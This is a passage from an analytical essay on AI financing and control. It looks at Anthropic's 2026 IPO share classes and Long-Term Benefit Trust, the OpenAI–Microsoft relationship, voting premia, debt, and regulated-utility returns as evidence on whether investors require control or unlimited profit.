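Microsoft wanted technology as well as money. In a July 2022 email in Internal Tech Emails' *OpenAI x Microsoft*, Nadella told colleagues that he wanted Microsoft to own chips, computing infrastructure and the intellectual property in the models. He wrote that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny". He was prepared to take other risks about how Microsoft would make money if it could get the technology and keep a capable team of its own. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to sell products based on OpenAI's technology and let it place 20 engineers at OpenAI, about a tenth of its engineering staff.

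The email gives some support to the control premise, but Nadella wanted control over Microsoft's own future. He could get that from a licence and a team of engineers, without the power to choose OpenAI's directors or decide whether its models were safe to release.

Microsoft's willingness to accept caps is therefore weak evidence that a pension fund or a venture capital firm would accept them. These investors have no cloud to rent out and no software to improve with OpenAI's models, so the capped return would be their whole reward. A universal cap on share returns might shift the financing of AI towards Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers, even if it hardly reduced the total. Preventing this would also require limits on revenue-sharing agreements and checks on cloud contract prices, since a supplier could make up for a capped return by charging the AI company more for computing.

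## Investors who paid without getting control

Microsoft had more ways to profit from OpenAI than ordinary investors do, so an initial public offering is a better test of whether investors will pay without getting control. In November 2026, Anthropic sought more money in its offering than any company had ever raised in one, while giving investors almost no say in how it was run.

### Who controls Anthropic

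Outside investors had put in most of $141 billion but had little formal control even before the sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes a board with seven seats. Ordinary shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake, elected four. The investors' director had some say over new share issues that would dilute existing owners, and loops thinks the investors probably had further rights under an unpublished agreement.

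Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, sets out five classes of shares for the listed company:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and earlier investors | One per share, but together only 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
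| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | No |

Anthropic's trust elects four directors, and the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Class F always has more votes than Class A, so the founders choose those three. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the Class F share, though together the seven own only about a tenth of the company, going by the holdings in Financial Express. Anthropic told buyers that they generally couldn't affect the result of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

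The one exception is that if the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders could deadlock if one left and the other six divided three against three.

The founders' control has no fixed end date. A founder leaves the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If the group has fewer than three members for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear without compensation, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Even then, shareholders could not replace the board quickly. KSL reports that directors would start to serve three-year terms,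 with about a third up for election each year.

The trust's share also has no end date, but its power is less direct than the founders'. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, except by electing directors willing to do so. In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, and under the rules then in force the chief executive broke ties. Amodei would therefore have decided any vote that split the three directors chosen by the trust from the other three.

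Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as also allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff who could help are mostly those who have made such pledges. Before the listing, loops found no such power in the company's charter and assumed that the trust's own agreement, which is not public, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

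None of this gives public buyers of Class A shares any control, even if the founders and the trustees disagree about which of them has final authority.

### What buyers paid

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78. It then raised the number on sale from 825 million to 980 million and sold them at $83, for $81.3 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks managing the sale had used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the public sale to $93.5 billion. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

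The offering came in a bad month for technology shares, with the Nasdaq down more than 11% since early October, but Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors sought nearly seven times the shares available.

Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares, which generally have no votes. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each; AMD bought $2.5 billion; Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron bought $1 billion each; and TSMC bought $500 million, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

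The private purchases are weaker evidence. Google's and AMD's purchases counted towards earlier commitments, so neither was an entirely new decision in November. Most of the seven buyers also supply chips or computing, as Microsoft did for OpenAI.

Some public investors also bought for reasons that had little to do with control. Index funds have to buy shares in any company that joins the index they track, however it is run. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* cites an estimate that they would account for about 28% of the shares on offer, or roughly $19 billion. Other buyers may have meant to sell on the first morning, when the price briefly reached $111.50. Even so, tens of billions of dollars came from investors who could have refused and had plenty of time to read about the share classes.

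A successful sale doesn't show that buyers were indifferent to control. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. They may have, but a discount of 5% or 10% would be too small to detect. Estimates of the company's value in the months before the sale ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion, and the final figure was about $1.5 trillion.

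The sale refutes the strong investor version of the control premise, that outsiders won't pay for frontier AI unless they control it, because buyers paid a record sum for limited control. But nothing capped what they could earn, so the sale didn't test whether investors would accept limits on both control and returns. As the earlier hold-up example showed, an investor may accept either limit alone but refuse both together.

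Buyers also had some reason to trust the people in charge. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's remaining stake at more than $18 billion, so the founders would lose a lot of money if the shares fell, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. The trustees have no such stake, which makes investors' acceptance of the trust more striking, unless they expected it to do very little. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and a buyer who agreed would have little reason to worry that trustees might shelve a profitable model. If they did shelve one, Anthropic might have a harder time selling shares next time.

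Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, citing its choice not to develop image and video generators despite their commercial appeal. At the ceremony that opened trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. Investors may have believed these statements and paid anyway, or they may have heard similar promises before and discounted them.

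### Founders who kept the votes

Elon Musk's SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares in June 2026, or $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to buy more, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. The sale left power concentrated in Musk's hands. The shares sold at $135, rose above $200, fell to about $108 and were back near the original price by November. SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet as well as running the chatbot Grok, so investors weren't paying only for AI. But they too bought shares in a company they couldn't control, and it had neither seven founders checking one another nor a trust choosing most of the board.

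The two sums can't show whether Anthropic's trust cost it money, because the businesses are too different and the two sales took place in very different months.

Founder control is much older than these sales. Meta's ordinary shares have one vote each and Mark Zuckerberg's special shares have ten, which gives him about 61% of the votes with roughly an eighth of the shares. The public can buy Alphabet shares with one vote or none, while the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shares with ten votes and together have a narrow majority of the votes.

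Alphabet and Meta plan to spend $330–350 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly half of the total for the four largest spenders. So a large part of the money for AI comes from companies whose outside shareholders couldn't stop the spending even if they all voted against it. Lichtenberg notes that big investors have campaigned against unequal voting rights for years but keep buying shares in companies that have them. In 2025, 41% of American companies going public had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

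At Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, outside investors bought shares without getting control, but the founders had it. These sales therefore don't refute the claim that founders need control, because none of them shows that Musk or Zuckerberg would have built the same company under a board that could dismiss him.

Anthropic provides weak evidence against the founder version of the argument. Its founders worked for years under an arrangement that would let a trust choose most of their board. But they had designed the trust themselves, and when they went public they added the Class F share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that because the founders had split their stake evenly, they would otherwise have had only a limited voice once the company had public shareholders. They wanted the extra votes, but nobody knows whether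 they would have left without them.

Benjamin Mann is perhaps a better example. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder, but he isn't in the group that controls the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. He has stayed anyway, but he is only one person, and working under colleagues he knows well is quite different from working under a board chosen by strangers.

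Amazon and Microsoft also count against the founder version. Neither has a founder as chief executive or a founder with a majority of the votes, yet together they plan $390 billion of capital spending for 2026, slightly more than Alphabet and Meta combined. A defender can reply that professional managers are good at building data centres once someone else has shown that the technology works. That reply would limit the founder version to a company's early years, when the sums are smallest.

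### The price of a vote

Economists have tried to measure what control is worth by comparing the prices of two kinds of share in the same company that carry similar claims on returns but different voting rights. If the voting share costs 105 and the non-voting share 100, the voting premium is 5%.

Luigi Zingales (1995), in *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?*, found an average premium for voting rights of about 10% in American companies during the late 1980s. He explained it by the chance of a fight for control. A small shareholder's vote is normally useless, but two rivals who both want the company may bid for it. If such a fight has a 10% chance and would add 50 to the price of each voting share, the vote is worth about 5 today. If a founder already has a majority of the votes, the fight can't happen, and a small shareholder's vote is worth almost nothing.

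Alphabet's shares fit this explanation well. Its one-vote and non-voting shares usually trade within a percent or two of each other, because neither kind can outvote Page and Brin. The explanation also accounts for why Google and Nvidia paid $83 for Anthropic's non-voting shares, the same price the public paid for voting ones. The public's votes couldn't decide anything, so the equal price is very weak evidence of what real control of Anthropic would be worth.

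In *The Value of Corporate Voting Rights and Control* (2003), Tatiana Nenova used share prices from 661 companies in 18 countries to estimate the value of a controlling block of votes. The block was worth about 2% of a company's value in the United States and more than a quarter in Italy and France. Differences in law and in companies' own rules explained about two-thirds of the variation. Where courts stop a controlling owner from taking the company's money, other investors have less to fear and votes are cheaper. Investors therefore want control partly for protection, which a government can provide without giving them any votes.

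Zingales's 10% allows a rough estimate of what withholding control might have cost Anthropic. It issued about 1.1 billion new shares at $83. If buyers would have paid 10% more per share to get real control, Anthropic could have raised the same money with about 100 million fewer shares, which is less than 0.6% of the company. Even at 20% more, the cost to existing owners would have been about 1% of the company.

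A young company would lose more. If it could raise the money it needs by selling 30% of itself in voting shares, it would have to sell 33% in non-voting shares. The founders would dislike this, but it would rarely be a reason for them to give up.

The estimate may be too low for AI. The premium reflects the benefits of controlling an ordinary company, such as use of a corporate jet or jobs for relatives, and control of an advanced AI system could be worth far more. It is also based on the prices at which shares trade, and a founder might demand many times the premium to give up control.

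Research on companies with unequal votes shows that investors care who holds the votes, at least eventually. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American companies tended to be worth less the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the money. At Anthropic that gap is already wide, and it will grow as the founders give their shares away. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that companies with unequal votes start out more highly valued than similar ones with equal votes, but lose the advantage within about a decade. Investors seem to trust founders most at the start, which is also when the companies need the money.

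Lichtenberg also cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that are harder to interpret. Technology companies that went public with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4 points. Perhaps buyers paid too little at first because they disliked having fewer votes, which would mean the voting structure lowered the share price. Or perhaps founder-led companies did better than anyone expected, in which case the voting structure may not have affected the price.

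### Lenders

Lenders accept tighter limits than any of these shareholders. A bond pays fixed interest however well the company does, and its owner can't vote for the board. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and Mowshowitz reports that its junior debt, which it repays after its other debt, yields around 8.5%.

Many investors pay without getting control. Bank of America counted about $121 billion of bonds sold by five of the largest data-centre builders in 2025, more than four times their yearly average over the previous five years. Meta alone sold $30 billion in October 2025. Borrowing sped up in 2026, and in two weeks that autumn Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold notes and shares worth more than half of the five builders' 2025 bond total.

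Lenders can accept such terms because they have other protection. One kind is collateral, property that they can take and sell if the borrower doesn't pay. Suppose a lender puts up 100 at 8.5% and sees a 10% chance of default. If the lender would recover only 20 after a default, the expected payoff is

0.9 × 108.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 99.65

which is less than the loan. With collateral that would fetch 70, it rises to 104.65. The collateral adds 5 to the expected payoff without giving the lender a say in anything the company does while it keeps paying.

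The other main protection is covenants, which are promises in the loan contract. A borrower might promise to keep a certain amount of cash, not to borrow more against the same assets, or not to sell them. If it breaks a promise, the lenders can usually demand their money back early, which in practice gives them strong influence over what the company does next. This is much like the conditional control that Aghion and Bolton recommended for less promising projects.

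Lenders ask for more protection when the borrower is weaker. Meta and Alphabet earn so much that they can sell bonds with few covenants and no collateral. CoreWeave, a financially much weaker company that rents out AI computers, borrowed $2.6 billion in July 2025 to fulfil a contract with OpenAI, and its lenders took a claim on the assets of the subsidiary that would do the work. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is somewhere in between. Funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, took 80% of the $27 billion project, partly with borrowed money, and Meta agreed to rent it. Meta can leave after four years, but it guaranteed part of the building's value for the first 16 years.

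This debt is good evidence that investors will provide a great deal of money without getting votes or a share of large profits, but it can't replace shares entirely. If lenders funded 60 of a company's 100 in assets and shareholders funded 40, the assets can lose 40 in value before the lenders lose anything. Lenders accept a limited return because shareholders take the first losses, and shareholders want a higher return for taking them. Debt also suits buildings and chips, which someone else could use, better than it suits a research programme that may fail and leave nothing to sell.

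### Influence without votes

OpenAI's investors had no votes on its board either, but in November 2023 they got much of what they wanted. This is the most serious problem with using sales of non-voting shares to test the control premise. Perhaps investors accept weak formal rights because they expect to have influence anyway.

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. By Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Late on Tuesday, the company announced an agreement to bring him back.

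The directors could choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. If all the researchers had left, the nonprofit would have kept full control of the company, but the company would have had very little left in it.

The employees had a financial reason to act, because they were about to sell some of their shares and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. Many were also loyal to him or thought the board had explained itself badly, which probably motivated some of them too. Their threat and Microsoft's offer depended on each other, so it's hard to say what either would have achieved alone.

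The directors' formal power did get them something. Altman returned without his board seat, an outside law firm investigated his dismissal, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat and gave it up in July 2024. It apparently didn't think it needed much formal power, even after a weekend in which it might have lost most of its investment.

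These events weaken both sides of the argument about control. Defenders of private control can no longer say that investors without votes are powerless. OpenAI's board also turned out to be much less independent than its legal documents suggested, so critics can't cite Microsoft's investment as proof that investors will accept a truly independent board. An investor who watched that board back down might reasonably expect Anthropic's trustees to do the same.

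Not every investor has this kind of influence. Some of OpenAI's venture investors considered suing over Altman's dismissal, but unlike Microsoft, they had no jobs to offer its staff. The buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares have even less influence, because there are many of them and the company already has their money. Because they had much less informal power than Microsoft, their bids for the shares are better evidence against the control premise than anything that happened at OpenAI.

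Anthropic's partners and staff could put more pressure on it. Cloud marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in about 48% of its revenue, according to International Business Times Australia. Google's shares don't let it vote on board members, but Anthropic would find it very hard to ignore a threat from Google to stop selling Claude or withhold computing power. Anthropic's engineers could also leave for a rival, as OpenAI's nearly did.

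Investors' influence may depend on how soon Anthropic needs to raise more money. It had spent little of its earlier funding by June and has since raised over $100 billion more, so it could probably disappoint shareholders for some time. But Business Today reports computing commitments of more than $70 billion over the next twelve months and far more in later years. If revenue stops growing fast enough to pay for them, Anthropic will have to ask investors for more money, and they could then ask for changes that they don't have the votes to impose.

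## Utilities: private investment under regulated returns

Anthropic's new shareholders accepted almost no control over the company, but nothing limits what they can earn from it. Investors in a regulated utility, by contrast, elect the board, but a public regulator decides how much profit the company should make. According to *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), such private companies serve three-quarters of American electricity and gas customers. Major American utilities now spend more than $90 billion a year on electricity transmission and distribution, about an eighth of what the four largest AI spenders planned for 2026. Private investors therefore do not always require unlimited profit. The relevance of utilities to AI depends on why their investors accept the limit and what has made them refuse it.

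### How a regulator sets the revenue

A utility usually has a local monopoly, and in exchange it lets a regulator set its prices. Under rate-of-return regulation, the regulator works out how much revenue the company needs:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × capital invested)

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years it lasts. Suppose an electricity company has $1 billion invested in power lines and substations. Half the money came from lenders, who charge 5%, and half from shareholders, to whom the regulator allows 9%. The average return is 7%. Ignoring taxes, the calculation is:

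| | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Operating costs | 150 |
| Depreciation over 25 years | 40 |
| Interest to lenders (5% of 500) | 25 |
| Return to shareholders (9% of 500) | 45 |
| Revenue needed | 260 |

If the company sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours, the regulator sets the price at 13 cents each. That price usually stays in force until the next review, so shareholders earn more than 9% if the company cuts its costs and less if demand falls.

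The 9% is the hardest figure to choose because the regulator can look up what lenders charge but can't observe what shareholders require. Many regulators use the capital asset pricing model, which estimates the required return from how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market. Small changes in the assumptions give quite different answers, and the company argues for the higher ones. In the example, each extra percentage point costs customers $5 million a year.

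### The return that attracts capital

The American legal standard for this choice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Power Commission et al. v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944). The commission had ordered Hope, a West Virginia company, to cut its prices by about $3.6 million a year, which would leave it a return of 6.5%. Hope wanted at least 8%, on a much higher valuation of its property.

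The Court upheld the cut. It said a company can't call rates unjust if they let it operate successfully, stay financially sound, attract capital and compensate investors for their risks. The commission could choose how to value the property, and anyone challenging the resulting rates had to show convincingly that their overall effect was unreasonable.

This legal minimum is close to the incentive argument. Later courts have held that regulators must give investors the chance to earn enough to attract capital. But once rates do that, investors can't demand more by pointing to what an unregulated company might earn. The Court also said that regulation doesn't guarantee a profit.

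### Too much return and too much investment

American regulators seem to allow utilities higher returns than shareholders require. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected four decades of decisions on the major privately owned electricity and gas utilities and compared the allowed returns on equity with several estimates of what shareholders required. Over the past three decades, the allowed returns were one to five percentage points higher. Comparisons with bond yields and with British regulators' decisions also showed a large gap.

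Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest several reasons. Companies request a review quickly when their cost of capital rises but delay one when it falls. Regulators often lack the staff and financial expertise to challenge them, and tend to choose round numbers. Returns were lower in fully litigated cases, although those cases may have differed in other ways. The estimated cost to customers averages about $7 billion a year, ranging from $3 billion to $11 billion depending on the method.

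The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson predicted in 1962 that a generous return would also lead utilities to invest too much. Suppose the shareholders in the earlier example require only a 7% return but the regulator allows 9%. The company expects a shortage of power on hot afternoons. It could build a $100 million substation, which would cost $10 million a year, including depreciation and the returns its investors require. Or it could pay factories $9 million a year to use less power on those afternoons. The payments are cheaper, but they are an operating cost, on which shareholders earn nothing. The substation would earn shareholders $1 million a year more than they require, so the company has a reason to build it.

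In Averch and Johnson's model, the company treats capital as if its cost were

r − (λ / (1 − λ)) × (s − r)

where r is the true cost of capital, s is the allowed return, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how tightly the limit restricts profit. If r is 6%, s is 7% and λ is a half, the company plans as though capital cost only 5%. It therefore uses more machinery and less labour than would be cheapest. The prediction depends on s being higher than r. If s falls below r, each new investment loses money for its owners, and they have no reason to make it.

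Economists long considered the evidence for this effect weak. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis tested it by following the same companies over time as the gap between their allowed and required returns changed. In the 2025 version of their paper, an extra percentage point in that gap was associated with 3–4% more capital, mostly in local distribution networks. The later version, *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026), gives 2–4%. Something else that changed at the same companies could explain part of this association.

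If the estimate is right, a modest cut in a generous return would reduce investment only slightly. But the 2–4% refers to the whole stock of capital, which utilities build up over decades. For a company whose stock grows by 5% a year, a 3% loss would equal more than half of one year's growth. The estimate also comes from companies that mostly earned more than the required return, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if a regulator set returns below that level.

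As with a profit cap, setting the return too high probably does less harm than setting it too low. Most of the $7 billion goes from customers to shareholders, and only a small part goes to unnecessary equipment, whereas too low a return may leave a city with failing pipes.

### Who carries the risk

British governments have used regulated returns to finance projects much riskier than a substation. The Thames Tideway Tunnel is a 25-kilometre sewer under London that cost more than £4 billion. Its investors, who included the insurer Allianz and several pension funds, won the contract in 2015 by bidding a return of 2.497% a year above inflation on the capital, fixed until after construction. Few investors would accept so low a return on a deep tunnel if they had to bear all the risk.

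Investors in the tunnel didn't have to wait a decade for their first income, because Thames Water's customers began paying for it through their bills during construction. The government also agreed to step in if costs rose far above the plan or if commercial insurance became unavailable. In an extreme case, it would either provide the extra money or cancel the project and compensate the investors.

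The government used a similar model for Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in Suffolk estimated to cost £38 billion. In the July 2025 deal, private investors and the French state company EDF took 55% of the shares, and the British state kept 45%. Electricity customers contribute during construction, and investors don't have to keep paying if costs pass an agreed ceiling. The state's National Wealth Fund is also providing most of the debt. Even so, the allowed return on shares during construction is roughly 11% above inflation. This isn't directly comparable with Tideway's 2.497%, which covers debt as well as shares. Nuclear construction has a long record of delays and overruns, however, and investors evidently wanted compensation for that risk.

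These projects are good evidence that private investors will accept a low limit on their returns, but much weaker evidence that a government can impose such a limit and do nothing else. The public protected investors against losses in exchange, and at Sizewell it also supplied much of the money. If a government offered AI investors the same bargain, taxpayers or customers would have to cover the cost of data centres that nobody wanted to use.

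### Opening a network to rivals

European telecoms regulation may have deterred investment, although it never directly limited profit. From the late 1990s, European Union rules required the former national monopolies to rent parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. The owner of a new line bore the loss if demand was weak, but competitors could share the gain if demand was strong by renting the line at a price based on its cost. Being able to rent also gave competitors less reason to build their own lines.

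Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 fixed-line companies in 20 EU countries between 1997 and 2006. They scored each country from 0 to 1 according to how many of five access rules it had adopted, and measured infrastructure by the value of each company's physical assets. They estimated that a 0.5 rise in the score, about the average change in the older member states from 1997 to 2002, eventually reduced the former monopolies' infrastructure by 47% and increased their competitors' by 96%. The former monopolies were much larger, so the estimated net loss across the EU was €16.4 billion, or almost 23% of all infrastructure.

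That total is probably far too high, even if everything else in the study is right. Grajek and Röller estimated changes in logarithms and read them directly as percentages, which works well only for small changes. A fall of 0.47 in the logarithm is a fall of about 37%, and a rise of 0.96 is a rise of about 160%. In the sample, infrastructure averages €2,350 million for a former monopoly and €463 million for all its competitors together. At those sizes, the competitors' gains would offset most of the former monopoly's large loss, and the net loss would be about €130 million per country, or 4–5% of infrastructure, instead of €660 million.

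The result also depends on the method, since a simple regression found no significant effect of the rules on investment. Grajek and Röller think this is because regulators gave competitors easier access where the former monopolies had built more, which would hide any harm the rules did. To correct for this, they used influences on regulation that should not affect investment directly, such as the rules in neighbouring countries and the governing parties' attitudes to European integration. This approach is reasonable, but it left them with 110 observations and an imprecise estimate for the former monopolies.

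Grajek and Röller (2011, *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*) disclosed in their slides that Deutsche Telekom, which had to open its own network under these rules, initiated and supported the research. That doesn't make the findings wrong. Cambini and Rondi mention a 2007 study by Waverman and colleagues that also found that regulated wholesale prices discouraged investment, but an earlier study that Grajek and Röller cite found that low access prices encouraged it. These findings don't settle whether customers were better off, because the rules were meant to lower prices and Grajek and Röller didn't measure the effect on prices.

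The closest equivalent for AI is the equal-service rule that Narechania and Sitaraman propose. The telecoms evidence suggests such a rule would change who invests as well as how much. It might discourage the company that builds the largest data centres while making it easier for others to start.

### Promises a government can break

Grajek and Röller's finding that regulators opened networks further after companies had built them is an example of hold-up by a government. Utilities are especially vulnerable to this because they can't move their cables to another country and because they sell mostly to local voters, who would like lower prices.

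Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They concluded that many kinds of regulation can work if something restrains the government from acting arbitrarily, and that without such restraint long-term investment won't take place. The five case studies show how this problem arises, but they can't show how much investment a given degree of distrust of the government prevents.

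Argentina sold its telephone network in November 1990 after receiving final bids from only three groups. According to Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, the government had promised the buyers monthly price adjustments for inflation and the exchange rate. In April 1991, it banned all such indexation as part of a plan to stabilise the economy, then got the companies to cut prices by 5%. It still expected them to meet their targets for new lines and repairs. The companies had already paid for the network, so leaving would have been expensive. They publicly repeated their investment plans, and by November they had negotiated prices linked to the dollar and American inflation.

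Jamaica tried to prevent this by leaving the regulator almost no choice. Its 1988 licences promised the telephone company an after-tax return of 17.5–20% on shareholders' equity for 25 years (Stirton and Lodge 2002, *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy*). The company's domestic arm then invested about $230 million between 1989 and 1991, borrowing almost half and funding the rest from its own earnings. Spiller thought the company might have expanded anyway with cheap foreign loans, but its international arm had invested slowly under the previous arrangements. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, call the rigid system a second-best solution that suited the country's institutions.

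Spiller also warned that such a high guaranteed return and such a long monopoly might tempt a later government to reopen the deal, which is more or less what happened. Stirton and Lodge recount that in 1998 the government licensed satellite operators, some of which let customers bypass the company's international service. When the company went to court, the attorney general argued that granting the 1988 licences had been unconstitutional. A guarantee that looks too generous may therefore be less secure than a modest one that voters will tolerate.

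Britain had neither a long record of regulating private utilities nor a constitution to protect their owners. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that investment in telecoms still jumped after privatisation. Britain regulated through licences, which the government couldn't rewrite at will.

AI developers are less exposed to this kind of hold-up than telephone companies are. Spiller notes that investors have less to fear when a company can use its assets elsewhere or sells mostly abroad. Chips can go to another data centre, and models can serve customers in other countries. But a half-finished data centre is as hard to move as a telephone network, and if growth slows, the government will have less reason to keep its word.

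### Railways and a water company

The historian Albro Martin made a stronger claim in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), arguing that regulation starved American railways of profit and then of investment. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to set maximum rates in 1906 and to suspend proposed increases in 1910. Wages and prices were rising, but the commission repeatedly refused the rate increases the railways asked for. Martin argued that the lack of investment left the network unable to cope with wartime traffic, which led the federal government to take it over in December 1917.

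The sequence fits Martin's argument, but other things changed at the same time. A financial panic in 1907 made it harder to raise money. The network was also nearly complete, with its total length peaking in 1916, so building would probably have slowed under any regulator. Louis Brandeis, who represented shippers in the 1910 rate hearings, claimed that the railways could save a million dollars a day through better management. That figure was more rhetoric than measurement, but it is hard to know how much of the railways' trouble came from low rates and how much from waste. Martin was also arguing with the historian Gabriel Kolko, who thought the railways had wanted federal regulation because it protected them from competition.

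Congress seems to have accepted part of the complaint. A 1920 law required the commission to set rates that would give the railways as a whole a fair return, at first 5.5–6%. Any railway that earned more than 6% had to hand over half of the excess. The Windfall Clause is a similar idea.

Thames Water, which supplies about 16 million people in and around London, is a more recent case of investors refusing to pay. In March 2024, its shareholders declined to provide £500 million they had conditionally promised, saying the regulator's requirements made the company's plan "uninvestible". The company wanted to raise bills by 53% before inflation over five years, and the regulator later allowed 35%.

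These were pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, the patient investors that a regulated return is supposed to suit, so their refusal supports the return premise. But Severn Trent, a water company under the same regulator, had raised £1 billion from shareholders six months earlier. Thames Water had around £15 billion of debt, old and leaking pipes, and the prospect of large fines for spilling sewage. Neither the regulator nor the previous owners had stopped it from borrowing so much. Much of any new money would have gone to repairing the damage or protecting its lenders. An allowed return high enough for a healthy company may be far too low for one in that condition.

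### Where AI resembles a utility

The allowed return attracts money to utilities mostly because investors are fairly sure of getting it. Households can't switch to another water network, so a water company can spread the cost of a new pipe over forty years of bills. AI developers lack that security because their customers can move to a competitor within days, and a model that cost billions to train may be out of date within a year or so.

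A regulator could limit a developer's return to 10%, but it couldn't make customers buy the developer's models at prices high enough to earn that return. Investors would have their returns capped without the protection that utility investors get. To provide that protection, the government would have to guarantee the developer's revenue or give it a monopoly, which people who worry about the concentration of power in AI would be unlikely to welcome.

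Rate-of-return regulation might also encourage overspending. If developers earned a generous allowed profit on every dollar they put into data centres, Averch and Johnson's model predicts that they would build too many. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to limit profits to slow an AI race. A regulator could instead limit prices for several years and let companies keep what they save, as Britain did with telecoms. But the regulator would then have to predict the cost of running AI models, which changes much faster than the cost of a telephone call.

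Data centres themselves are a better match. Most of the building and its power connection should outlast several generations of chips, and a tenant such as Meta can sign a long lease. But there are few tenants, and some can leave early. If Meta left its Louisiana data centre after four years, the owners couldn't spread the loss over millions of households.

Regulated utilities already finance part of the power supply for AI. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulator allowed Entergy, the local electricity company, to build three gas power stations to serve Meta's data centre, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Entergy's shareholders earn a regulated return on this money. But the contract with Meta lasts 15 years, and a gas power station can run for 30 or more. If Meta doesn't renew, Entergy's other customers may have to pay the remaining cost. Private money is therefore available for this part of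 AI at limited returns, if someone else takes much of the long-term risk.

### Invention inside a regulated monopoly

Regulated utilities can invent new technology. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system under regulated prices, and researchers at Bell Labs, its research arm, produced the transistor in 1947, information theory in 1948 and the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Bell Labs is a counterexample to the objection, often made by critics of the comparison, that utilities maintain old technology while AI companies invent new technology.

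AT&T could afford this because it had a monopoly. Its local telephone companies paid a small percentage of their revenue towards research and other central services, and regulators generally let them recover the cost from customers. A failed experiment added a fraction of a cent to millions of telephone bills, so AT&T could fund research without expecting any single project to earn the enormous returns that venture capitalists count on.

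The government limited AT&T's gains further in 1956, when the company settled an antitrust case by signing a consent decree, a binding agreement approved by a court. AT&T had to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents for free and stay out of most businesses other than regulated telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) compared later citations of these patents with citations of similar patents owned by others. It found that other companies' inventions building on AT&T's patents increased by about 17%, mostly because of young and small companies outside telecommunications. It found no effect within telecommunications, where AT&T still kept competitors out.

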